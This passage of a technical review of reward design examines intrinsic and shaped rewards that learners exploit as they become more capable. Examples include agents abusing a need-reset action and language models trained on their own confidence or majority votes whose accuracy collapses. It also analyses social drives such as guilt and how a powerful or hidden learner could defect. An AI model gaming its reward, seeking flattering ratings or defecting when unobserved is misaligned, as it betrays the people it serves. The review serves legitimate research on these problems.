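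In some cases, the change was sudden. Once the agent's capability passed a threshold, it behaved in a qualitatively different way, and its score on the evaluation objective fell sharply. A designer who tested the reward on a learner just below the threshold would see no sign of the problem. Such a jump would be expected if an exploit takes several steps and earns extra reward only when the learner completes them all.

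Only two of the four changes, a larger model and longer training, clearly affected the learner's capability without changing the task. More precise actions and clearer observations also changed what the agent could do or see. An exploit that appears after such a change may have been physically impossible before, in which case a better planner with the old actions would not have found it.

These experiments also started with rewards that were misspecified for any learner, rather than giving a stronger learner a reward that an outer search had found for a weak one. They therefore show that the worst of the three outcomes can happen, but not how often it would happen to a reward that began as a useful aid.

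### Satisfied without solving the task

Metoyer's own study, from November 2026, tested whether limiting the total intrinsic reward prevents a learner from exploiting that reward. The reward again worked like bodily needs. The agent had three needs, for seeing new views, picking up objects and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5 in every episode, rose slowly, and fell when the agent satisfied it. The intrinsic reward on each step was the decrease in D, the sum of the squared needs.

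A reward of this form can't accumulate without limit. Over an episode of T steps, all the intermediate values cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - D_T \le D_0 = 3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$$

The agent also received up to 1 point for finishing the task, with less for finishing late. An agent that never finished could earn at most 0.75 in total. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each of two tasks, and in every layout the agent could earn more than that by finishing. A perfect planner would therefore finish the task with the settings under test.

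As in the earlier study, Metoyer then added an action that reset every need to zero. In one task, the agent had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. Agents trained with PPO solved it in 71 of 80 runs without the reset action and in 2 of 80 with it. In the second task, which also had a locked door, success fell from 20 of 20 runs to 0 of 20.

Even at the end of training, the failing agents' choices were almost as varied as random behaviour, so they were not just pressing the reset button over and over. They took the key in most episodes (73–92%) but rarely opened the door (14–17%). When Metoyer replayed the final policies in the first task, they collected 93–96% of the maximum intrinsic reward. The best ways of finishing the task would have earned more than twice as much in total.

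Metoyer suggested an explanation but did not test it. One of the agent's seven actions is the reset, so an agent that acts at random uses it about once every seven steps. That is frequent enough to keep its needs low and collect most of the intrinsic reward. The agent then mainly learns to time its resets a little better, while the large reward for finishing comes too rarely to have much effect.

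Adding a penalty for each reset changed the result abruptly. With no penalty, 1 of 20 runs solved the first task. With a penalty of 0.01, 3 runs did, and with 0.1 or 1, all 20 did. In a smaller version of the task, a perfect planner would stop using the reset once the penalty exceeded about 0.011.

The study varied the set of actions available to the agent, which changes the task rather than the learner's capability. It used one learning method and kept the neural network the same size throughout. The result is therefore not evidence that stronger learners do worse with a reward of this kind.

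If anything, it is evidence for the opposite, because the best plan was to use the reset once or twice and finish the task, so a learner that came closer to perfect planning should recover. In the corridor calculation, by contrast, the best plan under the old reward was itself bad, so a better learner would move away from the designer's goal.

The same homeostatic reward can also have a bad optimum. In the smaller version of the task without a reset, Metoyer calculated the best behaviour for different rates at which needs rise. At every tested rate up to 1/4 per step, a perfect planner reached the goal. At 1/2, it repeated a cycle that relieved its needs and never reached the goal. The limit on accumulated reward still applied, but needs rose so fast that keeping them down earned more reward than reaching the goal. Metoyer did not train agents at that rate.

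### Language models that reward themselves

Language models offer a chance to watch a learner change while its reward rule stays the same. In the usual training for mathematics, a model writes an answer and gets a reward if it matches the known solution. Some researchers instead use a signal that the model produces itself, such as its confidence. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, compared three such signals. One of them is

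$$r(x,y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here x is the question, y is the model's answer, and |y| is the answer's length in tokens, the words or word fragments a model writes one at a time. H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens and low when one token is nearly certain. The reward is therefore highest for answers the model writes with confidence, whether right or wrong.

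Zhang and colleagues trained several small Qwen models with a related reward called self-certainty. The table gives the percentage of problems the models solved on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, during training.

| Model | Before training | 20 steps | 40 steps | 60 steps | 80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base model | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| 3B instruction-tuned model | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |
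| 1.5B model trained on mathematics | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |

The base model, which had learned only to continue text, improved briefly and then became worse than it was at the start. The instruction-tuned model, which had been trained further to follow requests, started out better but declined from the beginning.

The base model's early gain came from putting its answers in the required format, with hardly any improvement in problem solving. Before training, it gave 291 right answers, but 31 of them were not in that format. After 20 steps, it gave 289 right answers, and all but one were in the required format. It no longer hesitated and rechecked its work until it ran out of space for a final answer.

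After 40 steps the model gave only 261 right answers. (The paper's text gives 235, which is the number of wrong ones.) It now used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often begin a change of approach. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a move from too little confidence to too much.

As with the foraging learners, the confidence reward made up for a limitation, in this case the model's tendency to hesitate. Once the model stopped hesitating, the reward kept increasing its confidence and began to damage its reasoning. The second model had little to gain because instruction tuning had already removed much of its hesitation.

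Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by mixing the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions. Mixtures with 5%, 10% or 15% of the instruction-tuned model started with fairly high entropy and improved significantly, while a mixture with 20% started with lower entropy and barely improved. This is one of the better-controlled comparisons because it varies the learner but keeps the task and the reward rule the same. However, the mixtures vary in confidence as well as ability, and the researchers attribute the difference in improvement to confidence.

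The mathematics model had half as many parameters as the base model but much more training in mathematics, and it kept improving throughout. The pattern therefore should not be described as one of weak and strong learners. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model's knowledge let it reason well even with little hesitation. The choice of reward also mattered. A 4B base model's score on MATH500 declined from the first measurement with self-certainty as the reward, but rose from 59.1% to 79.8% in 60 steps with the entropy reward above.

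Eighty steps may also be too few to show a decline. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) followed models for longer using majority voting, in which the model answers a question several times and is rewarded for each answer that matches the most common one. At first, this worked at least as well as rewarding correct answers on three benchmarks. Later, the answers increasingly agreed with each other but became less accurate. Performance eventually declined in nearly all the settings tested, and even the most stable collapsed after around 1,000 steps.

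Majority voting can reliably reward correct answers only if the majority is usually right. In *iReasoner* (2026), which trained models on images as well as text, the most common answer was right about three quarters of the time early in training and became more accurate as training continued. By the end, the model could answer 87% of the questions it had failed during training. However, the part of the system that wrote the questions changed along with the part that learned to solve them, so the improvement can't be credited to the solver's ability alone.

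*Learning to Generate via Understanding* (2026) reports that a weaker model gains more from rewarding itself. The model generated images and then judged how well they matched their descriptions. The weaker of two starting models raised its reward from 0.018 to 0.038, a larger proportional gain than that of the stronger model, which started at 0.045. But these numbers are the model's own reward, not an independent measure of image quality. Such rewards can be misleading, as in the majority-voting experiments, where the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

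All these language-model experiments reward confidence or agreement, which depend on the model itself, so training changes the scoring along with the learner. Part of the decline could come from the scoring becoming less accurate. That wouldn't happen with a reward that depends only on the outside world, such as the foraging experiments' reward for eating worms, because a better learner can't change what counts as a worm.

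## Ways to keep a reward useful as the learner improves

Researchers have developed three kinds of methods for keeping a reward useful as the learner improves. The first kind uses only extra rewards that provably leave the best behaviour unchanged. The second weakens an intrinsic reward once it starts to lower the score. The third keeps searching for a better reward while the learner learns.

### Extra reward that cancels out

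The simulated bicycle rider described earlier earned its bonus by riding in circles. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, simplifies this problem to four places in a row with the goal at the end. Moving onto the goal gives 100, and every other move gives −1. Suppose the designer adds 3 to every forward move except the last. The rider now gets 2 for moving forward and −1 for moving back, so each round trip gives 1. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, riding back and forth for long enough gives more total reward than reaching the goal.

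Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give the remedy. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and pays the learner for changes in potential:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the bicycle example γ is 1, the four places have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. Moving forward still earns a reward of 2, but moving back now earns −4. A there-and-back trip therefore earns −2 in total, just as before the designer added anything. The extra reward on any route from the first place to the goal adds up to 9, so it can't make one route better than another.

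The same cancellation happens with discounting. Over N steps, the extra reward adds up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The learner can't change the potential of its starting state. The other term, the discounted potential of the state it reaches, shrinks towards zero in an endless task, and in a task that ends, the designer can set the final potential to zero. Ng and colleagues proved that the extra reward doesn't change which policies are best. They also proved that a designer who knows nothing more about the world can guarantee this only with an extra reward of this form.

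The theorem doesn't depend on the learner, so it still holds after the learner improves. A perfect planner would behave the same with or without the extra reward. This rules out the failure in the hidden-worm calculation, where the old reward made a better planner prefer touring the grid to eating.

Shaping can still help a weak learner a lot. If Φ(s) equals the true value of acting perfectly from s, a planner with a correct model needs to look only one step ahead, because the next state's potential already includes the value of the later steps. Designers rarely know the true values, so they use estimates such as the distance to the goal.

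For Q-learning, the whole effect of shaping is in the starting values. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a learner that receives F with one that receives no extra reward but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. The amount by which each update tries to correct an entry is the same for both:

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) = r + \gamma\max_{a'}\big[Q(s',a')+\Phi(s')\big] - \big[Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)\big]$$

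The left side describes the learner with shaping, and the right side describes the learner with higher starting values. Their tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Nearly all common ways of choosing actions depend only on the differences between the actions' values, so the two learners behave identically under these methods.

This equivalence also shows how a badly chosen potential can delay learning, even though the theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same. If the starting values are too low, a Q-learner may take exponentially long to reach the goal for the first time. Optimistic starting values avoid this in deterministic environments.

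Learners that adjust a policy directly may gain even less. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, prove that shaping leaves the average update of a basic policy-gradient method unchanged and can make individual updates noisier. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) found that shaping sped up learning only marginally in a test on a simulated humanoid robot. Shaping did have a practical advantage, since its results depended much less on the size of the extra reward.

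### Why shaping cannot replace a lasting drive

Shaping can't help the learner that kept returning to an empty corridor because its model falsely predicted food there. The theorem holds for any transition probabilities, including the wrong ones in that model, so no potential changes which plan looks best to the learner.

The recency reward got the learner out by repeatedly rewarding variety. A potential can't do that, because its rewards cancel whenever the learner returns to where it started. A potential also couldn't replace the lasting reward for opening boxes, because it only acts like a change to the learner's starting values, which experience erases.

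*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) identifies shaping's assumption that the learner should end up with the behavior the evaluation objective would eventually produce. A limited learner may need a reward that leads to different behavior, but a designer who uses one has to accept that it can also change what a perfect learner does.

### Curiosity that the learner has to pay back

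Curiosity bonuses usually depend on everything the learner has seen so far, so the original form of shaping doesn't cover them. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, convert such bonuses into a form that preserves the best policy. The learner receives its bonuses as usual until the last step of an episode, when it loses their total, adjusted for discounting. A more general version takes each bonus back after a chosen number of steps. The proof requires that bonuses not depend on the learner's future actions.

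The researchers tested this in a small grid where the learner has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. An episode ends after 640 steps if the learner hasn't reached the goal. The bonus was proportional to 1/n on the nth visit to a position in an episode, so a learner could gain reward by loitering. The versions with repayment also subtract a running average from each bonus. These results are for the setting where the bonus distorted behaviour most.

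| Reward | Training steps before behaviour settled | Average steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | Never settled | 634.8 |
| With ordinary bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Bonus repaid at the end of the episode | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Bonus repaid after 10 steps | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| Bonus repaid after 1 step | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

With the ordinary bonus, the learner reached the goal but took longer than necessary. Subtracting the bonus within ten steps of giving it removed most of the delay. The theorem applies equally to subtracting it at the end of the episode, but this removed less of the delay because the learner had not yet found the best policy.

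Forbes and colleagues deliberately make the repayment hard to notice. The bonus is worthless to the learner because it will be taken back later, but the learner explores for it until it discovers this. The method therefore relies on the learner being slow to connect an action with a distant consequence. A learner that foresaw the repayment would ignore the bonus, which is safe but leaves it without help exploring. In an easier setting, learning was slower with repayment at the end of the episode than with the ordinary bonus. The researchers suggest that the learner had begun to ignore the bonus before it had solved the task.

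Long episodes cause a more basic problem, because the penalty that cancels a bonus must make up for the discounting between the two. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 after 1,000 steps takes a penalty of about 23,000. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are very rare. The ordinary bonus came from *random network distillation* (RND), which rewards an agent for reaching screens unlike those it has seen. The agent never scored a point when the bonus was cancelled at the end of the episode. It did score when each bonus was cancelled one step later, but significantly less than with the ordinary bonus.

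They also tried PIES, a method that shrinks the bonus steadily to zero, here by halfway through training. The agent did well at first, but its score dropped sharply as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. In theory, a fading bonus preserves the best policy because only the task reward remains at the end. In this game, the agent apparently still needed the bonus when it reached zero.

Their own method, ADOPS, keeps the bonus and corrects it only where it would make a bad action for the task look good, or the reverse. The agent learns to estimate future game score and future bonus separately. If it expects an action to earn less game score than its usual behaviour, the method lowers the bonus just enough to keep the action below average when score and bonus are combined. If it expects the action to earn at least as much, the method raises the bonus when necessary to keep the combined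 value from falling below average.

ADOPS scored higher than all earlier methods that preserve the best policy. A version that phased in the corrections once the agent's estimates had become more reliable significantly outscored the ordinary bonus over 20 runs. The proof assumes accurate estimates and a learning method that doesn't settle on a policy when a small change would clearly be better. Because the corrections use the agent's current estimates, they can change as it learns.

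### Reducing the bonus when it costs score

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, limit the influence of a bonus by checking what it does to the score. They want an agent to collect as much total reward as possible, bonus included, on condition that it scores as well on the task as an agent that cares only about the task. Nobody knows the best possible task score in advance, so their method, EIPO, trains two policies side by side. One pursues the task reward alone and serves as the yardstick, while the other pursues

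$$(1+\alpha)\,r^{E} + r^{I}$$

where r^E is the task reward and r^I is the bonus. The weight α changes during training according to

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha - \beta\,\big[J_E(\text{mixed}) - J_E(\text{task only})\big]$$

J_E is a policy's expected task score, which the method estimates, and β sets the size of the adjustment to α. If the mixed policy scores 80 and the yardstick policy scores 100, α rises and the task reward counts for more. If the mixed policy scores higher, α falls and the agent explores more freely.

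Chen and colleagues illustrated this in a small world with a goal at the top and a corridor at the bottom, where coloured dots moved to new places in every episode. An agent with a fixed bonus got distracted by the dots and did worse than one with no bonus. With EIPO, α fell for about the first half-million steps, levelled off as the agent began to find the goal, and rose after about a million steps.

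They then compared methods on 61 Atari games by estimating the probability that one would outscore another. An agent with the ordinary RND bonus had a 0.49 probability of beating an agent with no bonus, so the bonus did not help on average. With EIPO the probability was 0.65. In the games where curiosity was most useful, EIPO did about as well as the best version of the ordinary bonus, so it improved results elsewhere without losing the benefits of exploration.

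For an improving learner, the most relevant comparison is with a bonus that shrank on a fixed schedule, which EIPO had a 0.59 probability of beating. In most games α rose over time, consistent with a shrinking bonus, but in some it fell. In Carnival, it fell late in training just as the score jumped. The learner's need for a bonus does not always decline with experience, so adjusting the bonus to the measured need has an advantage over shrinking it on a fixed schedule.

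EIPO isn't proven to preserve the best policy, and it measures the agent against another limited learner. If neither policy has discovered a better way to play, the comparison won't show that the bonus is keeping the agent from finding it. EIPO's gains were also less consistent when it used a curiosity bonus other than RND. Chen and colleagues suggest that either the other bonus was worse or the settings they had chosen for RND didn't suit it.

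### Searching again while the learner learns

Weakening a bonus helps only if the bonus was roughly right to begin with. A more ambitious remedy is to keep solving the optimal reward problem as the learner changes. The exhaustive searches described earlier had to run a new lifetime for every candidate reward, whereas PGRD, Sorg, Singh and Lewis's 2010 gradient method, improves the reward during a single lifetime. Several of Sorg's results with planners used PGRD.

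PGRD treats the planner as a formula that turns reward weights into behaviour. It first estimates how a change in behaviour would affect the score on the evaluation objective, and then calculates how a change in each reward weight would affect behaviour. For the second step it differentiates through the planning calculation:

$$\nabla_\theta Q_d(o,a) = \nabla_\theta R(o,a) + \gamma\sum_{o'}\hat T(o'\mid o,a)\,\nabla_\theta Q_{d-1}(o',b^*)$$

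Here θ stands for the reward weights, o for what the learner observes, d for its planning depth and b* for the action its plan would take next. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient is the discounted total of each feature along the plan. If plans that begin with a certain move collect a lot of recency reward, raising the recency weight makes that move more likely. If the learner tends to get worms after such moves, PGRD raises the weight.

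Sorg and colleagues tested PGRD in the corridor world with planners that learned their model as they went. In this version, planners needed a depth of 6 to always foresee the food, and adjusting the reward significantly raised the score at every depth below that.

The choice of features mattered too. With a separate weight for every combination of observation and action, planners of every depth approached the best possible score. With a more compact reward that used a few recency features, planners of depth 3 to 5 approached that score faster, but the reward couldn't make up for the weakness of shallower planners, which never reached that level.

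In another experiment, the planner's model permanently lacked the walls between corridors. Learning took more than ten times as long, and the deeper planners were the slowest because they relied more on the false model. All of them still eventually reached the best possible score. Sorg and colleagues prove that if a reward has enough weights, the designer can set them to produce any desired behaviour, whatever the planner's model.

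PGRD works for planners, whose behaviour follows directly from their reward. A learner that adjusts its policy by experience needs a different calculation, because the reward affects what it does only through what it learns. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* supplies one, called LIRPG. The learner first updates its policy from θ to θ′ using both the task reward and a learned intrinsic reward with parameters η. The method then works out how a different intrinsic reward would have changed that update, and whether the change would have raised the task score:

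$$\nabla_\eta J_E = \nabla_{\theta'}J_E \;\nabla_\eta\theta'$$

LIRPG adjusts its intrinsic reward by differentiating through one learning step. It outperformed a learner trained on the task reward alone in all 15 Atari games tested, and by more than 10% of the human score range in 9 of them. The comparison favoured LIRPG somewhat, because the researchers chose its extra settings separately for each game and left the ordinary learner's settings at their defaults.

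In a second test, the researchers used the same LIRPG settings throughout for five simulated robots that received their task reward only once every 20 steps. The learned reward helped four of them and hurt the fifth, a four-legged robot called Ant. When the researchers trained the policy on the intrinsic reward alone, three robots did about as well as with both rewards, one did better and one did worse. By then, the learned reward contained much of the information in the task reward.

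One learning step is a short view, since a reward that helps now may lead the learner astray later. Gupta and colleagues' method, BARFI, looks at where the learner ends up. It lets the inner search run until the policy settles, and then adjusts the reward to raise the settled policy's task score. To avoid storing the whole course of training, BARFI uses the fact that a settled policy has an average update Δ of zero. If the designer nudges the reward parameters φ, the policy has to move just far enough to make the average update zero again:

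$$\frac{d\theta}{d\phi} = -\left(\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial\theta}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial\phi}$$

BARFI also favours rewards that work with a small discount factor, which encourages prompt feedback. The researchers tested it with designers' hints of varying quality, given as bonuses for certain actions or for speed. In CartPole, the score is the number of steps the learner keeps a pole balanced, up to 500. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to get up a hill, and the best possible score is roughly 1.

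| Use of the hint | CartPole, good hint | CartPole, bad hint | MountainCar, good hint | MountainCar, doubtful hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the task reward | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Converted to a difference, as in shaping | 9.0 | 500.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adjusted by BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

BARFI was the only method that did well in every column. Ng and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover hints about actions, so the second row is not a fair test of it. A learner that repeatedly follows a good hint worth c receives γc − c at each step, which is negative, so the conversion penalized the learner for following the hint.

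Gupta and colleagues also prove that a suitable reward can correct certain errors in the learning method. For example, many policy-gradient methods leave out a discount factor that the correct calculation includes, and a changed reward can restore its effect. That correction would be wrong for a learner without the error, so the designer would have to run the search again after fixing the algorithm.

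In all these experiments, the learner improved only through training. PGRD's planners learned better models as their rewards changed, but nobody deepened a planner or enlarged a network partway through. Each method bases its adjustments on the current learner, so it should eventually respond to such a change, but only after the change had affected the score. Until then, the improved learner would be pursuing the old reward. Gradient methods also make small adjustments and can get stuck at a reward that is better only than similar rewards. A sudden jump in ability, like those in the experiments on misspecified rewards, would be the hardest case.

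### The need for a score

EIPO compares task scores, ADOPS relies on estimates of them, and PGRD, LIRPG and BARFI adjust rewards to raise them. All five need to measure the evaluation objective, or something close to it, during learning. Shaping doesn't need this measurement, but it preserves whatever policy is best under the base reward. If that reward has a flaw, a shaped learner that becomes good enough will find it, just as an unshaped one would.

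Atari games meet these requirements unusually well. The program reports every change in score immediately, the score is by definition what the player should maximise, and an agent can lose thousands of games without hurting anyone. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* contrasts such games with tasks that aim to satisfy people, where a reward can be hard to define.

"Treats people well" is even harder to measure. A designer could ask people to rate how a machine treated them, but people may rate flattery above an unwelcome truth. Some harms appear only months later, or affect people who are never asked. A more capable learner may also find ways to raise the ratings without treating anyone better, and a method that keeps adjusting its reward to raise the ratings would then reinforce that behavior.

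These remedies could weaken a social drive that works. Suppose a delivery robot's score is the number of parcels it delivers, and its designer adds an intrinsic reward for stopping to help people who have fallen. Helping reduces deliveries, so EIPO would shift weight from the helping reward to the parcels. Forbes and colleagues' 2024 method would take back the reward for helping by the end of the episode, and a perfect learner would then help only when that didn't reduce its deliveries. To preserve the drive under either method, the designer would first have to include the fallen people in the score.

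## Which limitations social drives may make up for

The helping reward hurt the delivery robot's score only because the score ignored the people the robot helped. In everyday life, kindness often benefits the person who shows it, since people return favours, avoid cheats and retaliate. Evolution could therefore favour a *social drive*, a drive whose reward depends on how others fare or what they think of the learner, even though the score in evolution is each individual's own reproductive success. Whether the drive would still produce kind behaviour in a more capable learner depends partly on why the drive was useful. There are at least four possible reasons.

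A social drive may make up for poor foresight or memory. Someone who steals from a neighbour gains at once but suffers later, when the neighbour retaliates or warns others. A learner that can't foresee this, or forgets who holds a grudge against it, does better if stealing feels bad immediately. With more foresight and a better memory, it would avoid stealing even without the drive, as long as it expected consequences. If it became so powerful that nobody could expose or punish it, foresight would no longer keep it from stealing.

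A drive may also make commitments credible. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions such as guilt help people partly because others can see them. Suppose two people could start a business in which either could cheat without the other finding out. Nobody would want a purely selfish partner, but people would accept someone who would plainly feel too guilty to cheat. Better planning can't replace this drive, because others would still correctly predict that a selfish planner would cheat. Skill at faking guilt might replace it, and a learner powerful enough to manage without partners wouldn't need it.

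A group of learners may need a social drive to reach cooperation that would benefit them all. Each may hold back because it doubts that the others will cooperate, even though none would gain by cheating. A drive that makes joint success more attractive can overcome this doubt. Learners that remember their partners' past choices and predict their next ones might cooperate without this drive. A learner with power over the others might make them cooperate.

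Finally, the learner may want others to do well for their own sake, as most parents do for their children. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives an example he calls Sympathy Reward, which comes from thinking that another person feels good. If so, gaining foresight, memory and power makes the learner better at getting what it wants without removing its reason to be kind.

To the learner, every drive is an end in itself. A guilty person wants to stop feeling guilty, whether or not guilt evolved to protect reputations. But the reason evolution or a designer kept a drive affects how strong it is and when it applies. A drive strong enough for its original purpose may therefore be too weak once that purpose disappears.

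### A bonus for cooperating

The *prisoner's dilemma* can illustrate this, though the example here is a calculation and not a reported experiment. In each round, the learner and a partner each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The partner cooperates until the learner defects, and then defects in every later round.

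The learner's discount factor is d, and its drive adds a bonus s for every round in which both players cooperate. The evaluation objective is the learner's own payoff over many rounds, without the bonus or the discount. The learner prefers to cooperate if

$$\frac{3+s}{1-d} \;\ge\; 5 + \frac{d}{1-d}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad s \ge 2-4d$$

Defecting earns 5 once and then 1 per round, while cooperating earns 3 every round. At d = 0.3 the learner needs a bonus of at least 0.8 to cooperate, and at d = 0.5 or above it needs none, so the bonus makes up for the learner's short-sightedness.

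Now suppose the partner can't retaliate and has to keep cooperating. Defecting then earns 5 in every round, while cooperating with a bonus of 0.8 earns only 3.8. The learner needs a bonus of 2, however far-sighted it is. A drive tuned for interactions between equals therefore fails when the learner gains power over its partner.

Secrecy has a similar effect. If the discount factor d is 0.9 and the partner detects each defection with probability q, a learner without a bonus cooperates only if q is at least 1/9. A bonus of 0.8 lowers this threshold to 1/21. The drive therefore still helps this far-sighted learner cooperate when q is between 1/21 and 1/9, but not if the learner hides its defections so well that q falls below 1/21.

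Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derived similar thresholds for self-interested learners without a social drive. In their game, a player who cooperates loses c and its partner gains b. Never forgiving a defection is a stable strategy only if the discount factor exceeds c/b, and even then it can break down when learners are very far-sighted and rarely explore. A more forgiving strategy, which returns to cooperation after both players defect, was more robust but requires a discount factor above c/(b − c).

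They also studied large populations in which players rely on reputation. If a player sees its partner's reputation with probability q, one simple form of cooperation is stable only when the discount factor times q exceeds c/b. Since the discount factor is below 1, this form of cooperation is not stable when q is below c/b, however patient the players are.

In the calculation, a search among equals could return 0.8 or any larger bonus, because they all produce the same behaviour there. It could return 2.5, for example, which would also protect a powerless partner. The learner would behave differently under the two bonuses only with powerless partners, and a search that included them and scored the learner by its own payoffs would favour the smaller bonus. *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026) reports that researchers still typically choose the strength of a social reward by trying a range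 of values, so their choice may depend on which partners the tests include.

A reward that directly includes the partner's payoff doesn't rely on retaliation. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* proposes adding other agents' rewards to an agent's own, weighted by genetic similarity. For two agents that share three of four genes, this turns a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which cooperating is always better. With a weight of 0.75 and the payoffs above, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 0.75 × 3 = 5.25, while defecting is worth 5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3.75 and defecting 1.75. The learner would not exploit a powerless partner, but it would also keep cooperating indefinitely with a selfish partner that exploits it.

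### Getting past distrust

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does. In a *Stag Hunt*, the only obstacle to cooperation is distrust. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but one who goes after it alone gets hurt. Either can safely gather food instead. If both hunt or both gather, neither gains by switching alone.

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, asked whether a designer who controls only one of the learners should make it care about the other. In one set of their games, each player gets 2 if both hunt, 1 for gathering, and −2 for hunting alone. A selfish learner should hunt only when it thinks its partner is at least 75% likely to join in. For a learner that values both players' payoffs equally, the threshold falls to 37.5%. This learner hunts sooner, its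 partner learns that hunting is safe, and both can end up better off.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that making either player more prosocial increases the range of starting beliefs from which both end up hunting. In their simulations with two learners, making one prosocial worked almost as well as making both. In a group of five, one prosocial learner helped a lot if it was at the centre of a star-shaped network, but much less if everyone played with everyone. When the group's success depended on whoever made the least effort, the learners coordinated poorly even if all five were prosocial.

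Peysakhovich and Lerer varied the game and the number of prosocial learners, but not how capable the learners were. In a simple Stag Hunt, the prosocial drive should do no harm once each player expects the other to hunt, because hunting is then best for both. The researchers warn that the drive can hurt a prosocial learner in other games, where a partner may exploit that learner, or when the partner doesn't adapt enough to start hunting.

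More sophisticated learners can sometimes learn to cooperate without a social drive. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) describes self-interested agents whose training accounts for their partners' learning. These agents learned to cooperate in standard social dilemmas by drawing on long records of earlier play.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) obtained cooperation with simpler training. Their agents played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma and could adapt to a partner during the game using the record of its moves. The partner was another learning agent in half the games and a program with randomly chosen habits in the other half. The agents had to work out which kind of partner they had from its behaviour.

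A partner can exploit an agent that adapts in this way by steering it into cooperating more than its fair share. When two agents tried this on each other, they pushed each other into learning to cooperate. But the agents ended up defecting if they trained only with each other, or if the researchers told them at the start whom they were playing.

Agents with more information about their partners therefore cooperated less. A more capable learner that could identify its partner immediately might cooperate less for the same reason. But Weis and colleagues changed what the agents knew and whom they trained with, and did not compare weaker and stronger learners.

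### Guilt, envy and shared rewards

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) added social rewards to agents in two more complicated five-player games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. In Harvest, apples grow back only if the players leave enough nearby apples unpicked. Players can also fine each other, which takes 1 point from the punisher and 50 from the target.

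Hughes and colleagues gave each agent i the reward

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(e_j-e_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(e_i-e_j,\,0)$$

Here r_i is the agent's ordinary reward, N is the number of players and e is a running total of each player's rewards, in which older rewards count less. The α term penalises having less than others and the β term penalises having more, which are simple versions of envy and guilt respectively.

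In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents settled into having two members do most of the cleaning, and the group collected many more apples than selfish agents did. Envy didn't help there. In Harvest, a single envious agent could make the group harvest sustainably by fining the greedy ones, but the fines wasted much of what the group had gained.

When the researchers delayed the guilt and envy signals, the benefit disappeared. The signals helped only when they came soon after the behaviour they were meant to correct, which supports the idea that social drives can make up for a lack of foresight. Far-sighted agents may still need these signals, though. Each agent earns more by picking apples as long as someone else cleans the river, so guilt also has to change what the agent finds rewarding.

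In a smaller experiment, one agent had all the apples and could press a button to send the uneaten ones to an agent in another room, who could do nothing in return. Guilty agents pressed it significantly more often than selfish agents, who had no reason to. Guilt can therefore produce generosity towards a powerless partner. In a related game, envious agents removed a richer neighbour's apples although they gained none themselves, so a social drive isn't necessarily prosocial. Hughes and colleagues kept the learners' capability fixed throughout.

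They had also chosen the form of the reward by hand. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) evolved it instead, in the same two games. A small neural network in each agent turned all five players' recent rewards into an intrinsic reward. When each agent evolved its own network and selection favoured high individual scores, randomly assembled groups did no better in Cleanup than agents without an intrinsic reward, which collected almost nothing. In Harvest, the groups did only moderately better than such agents.

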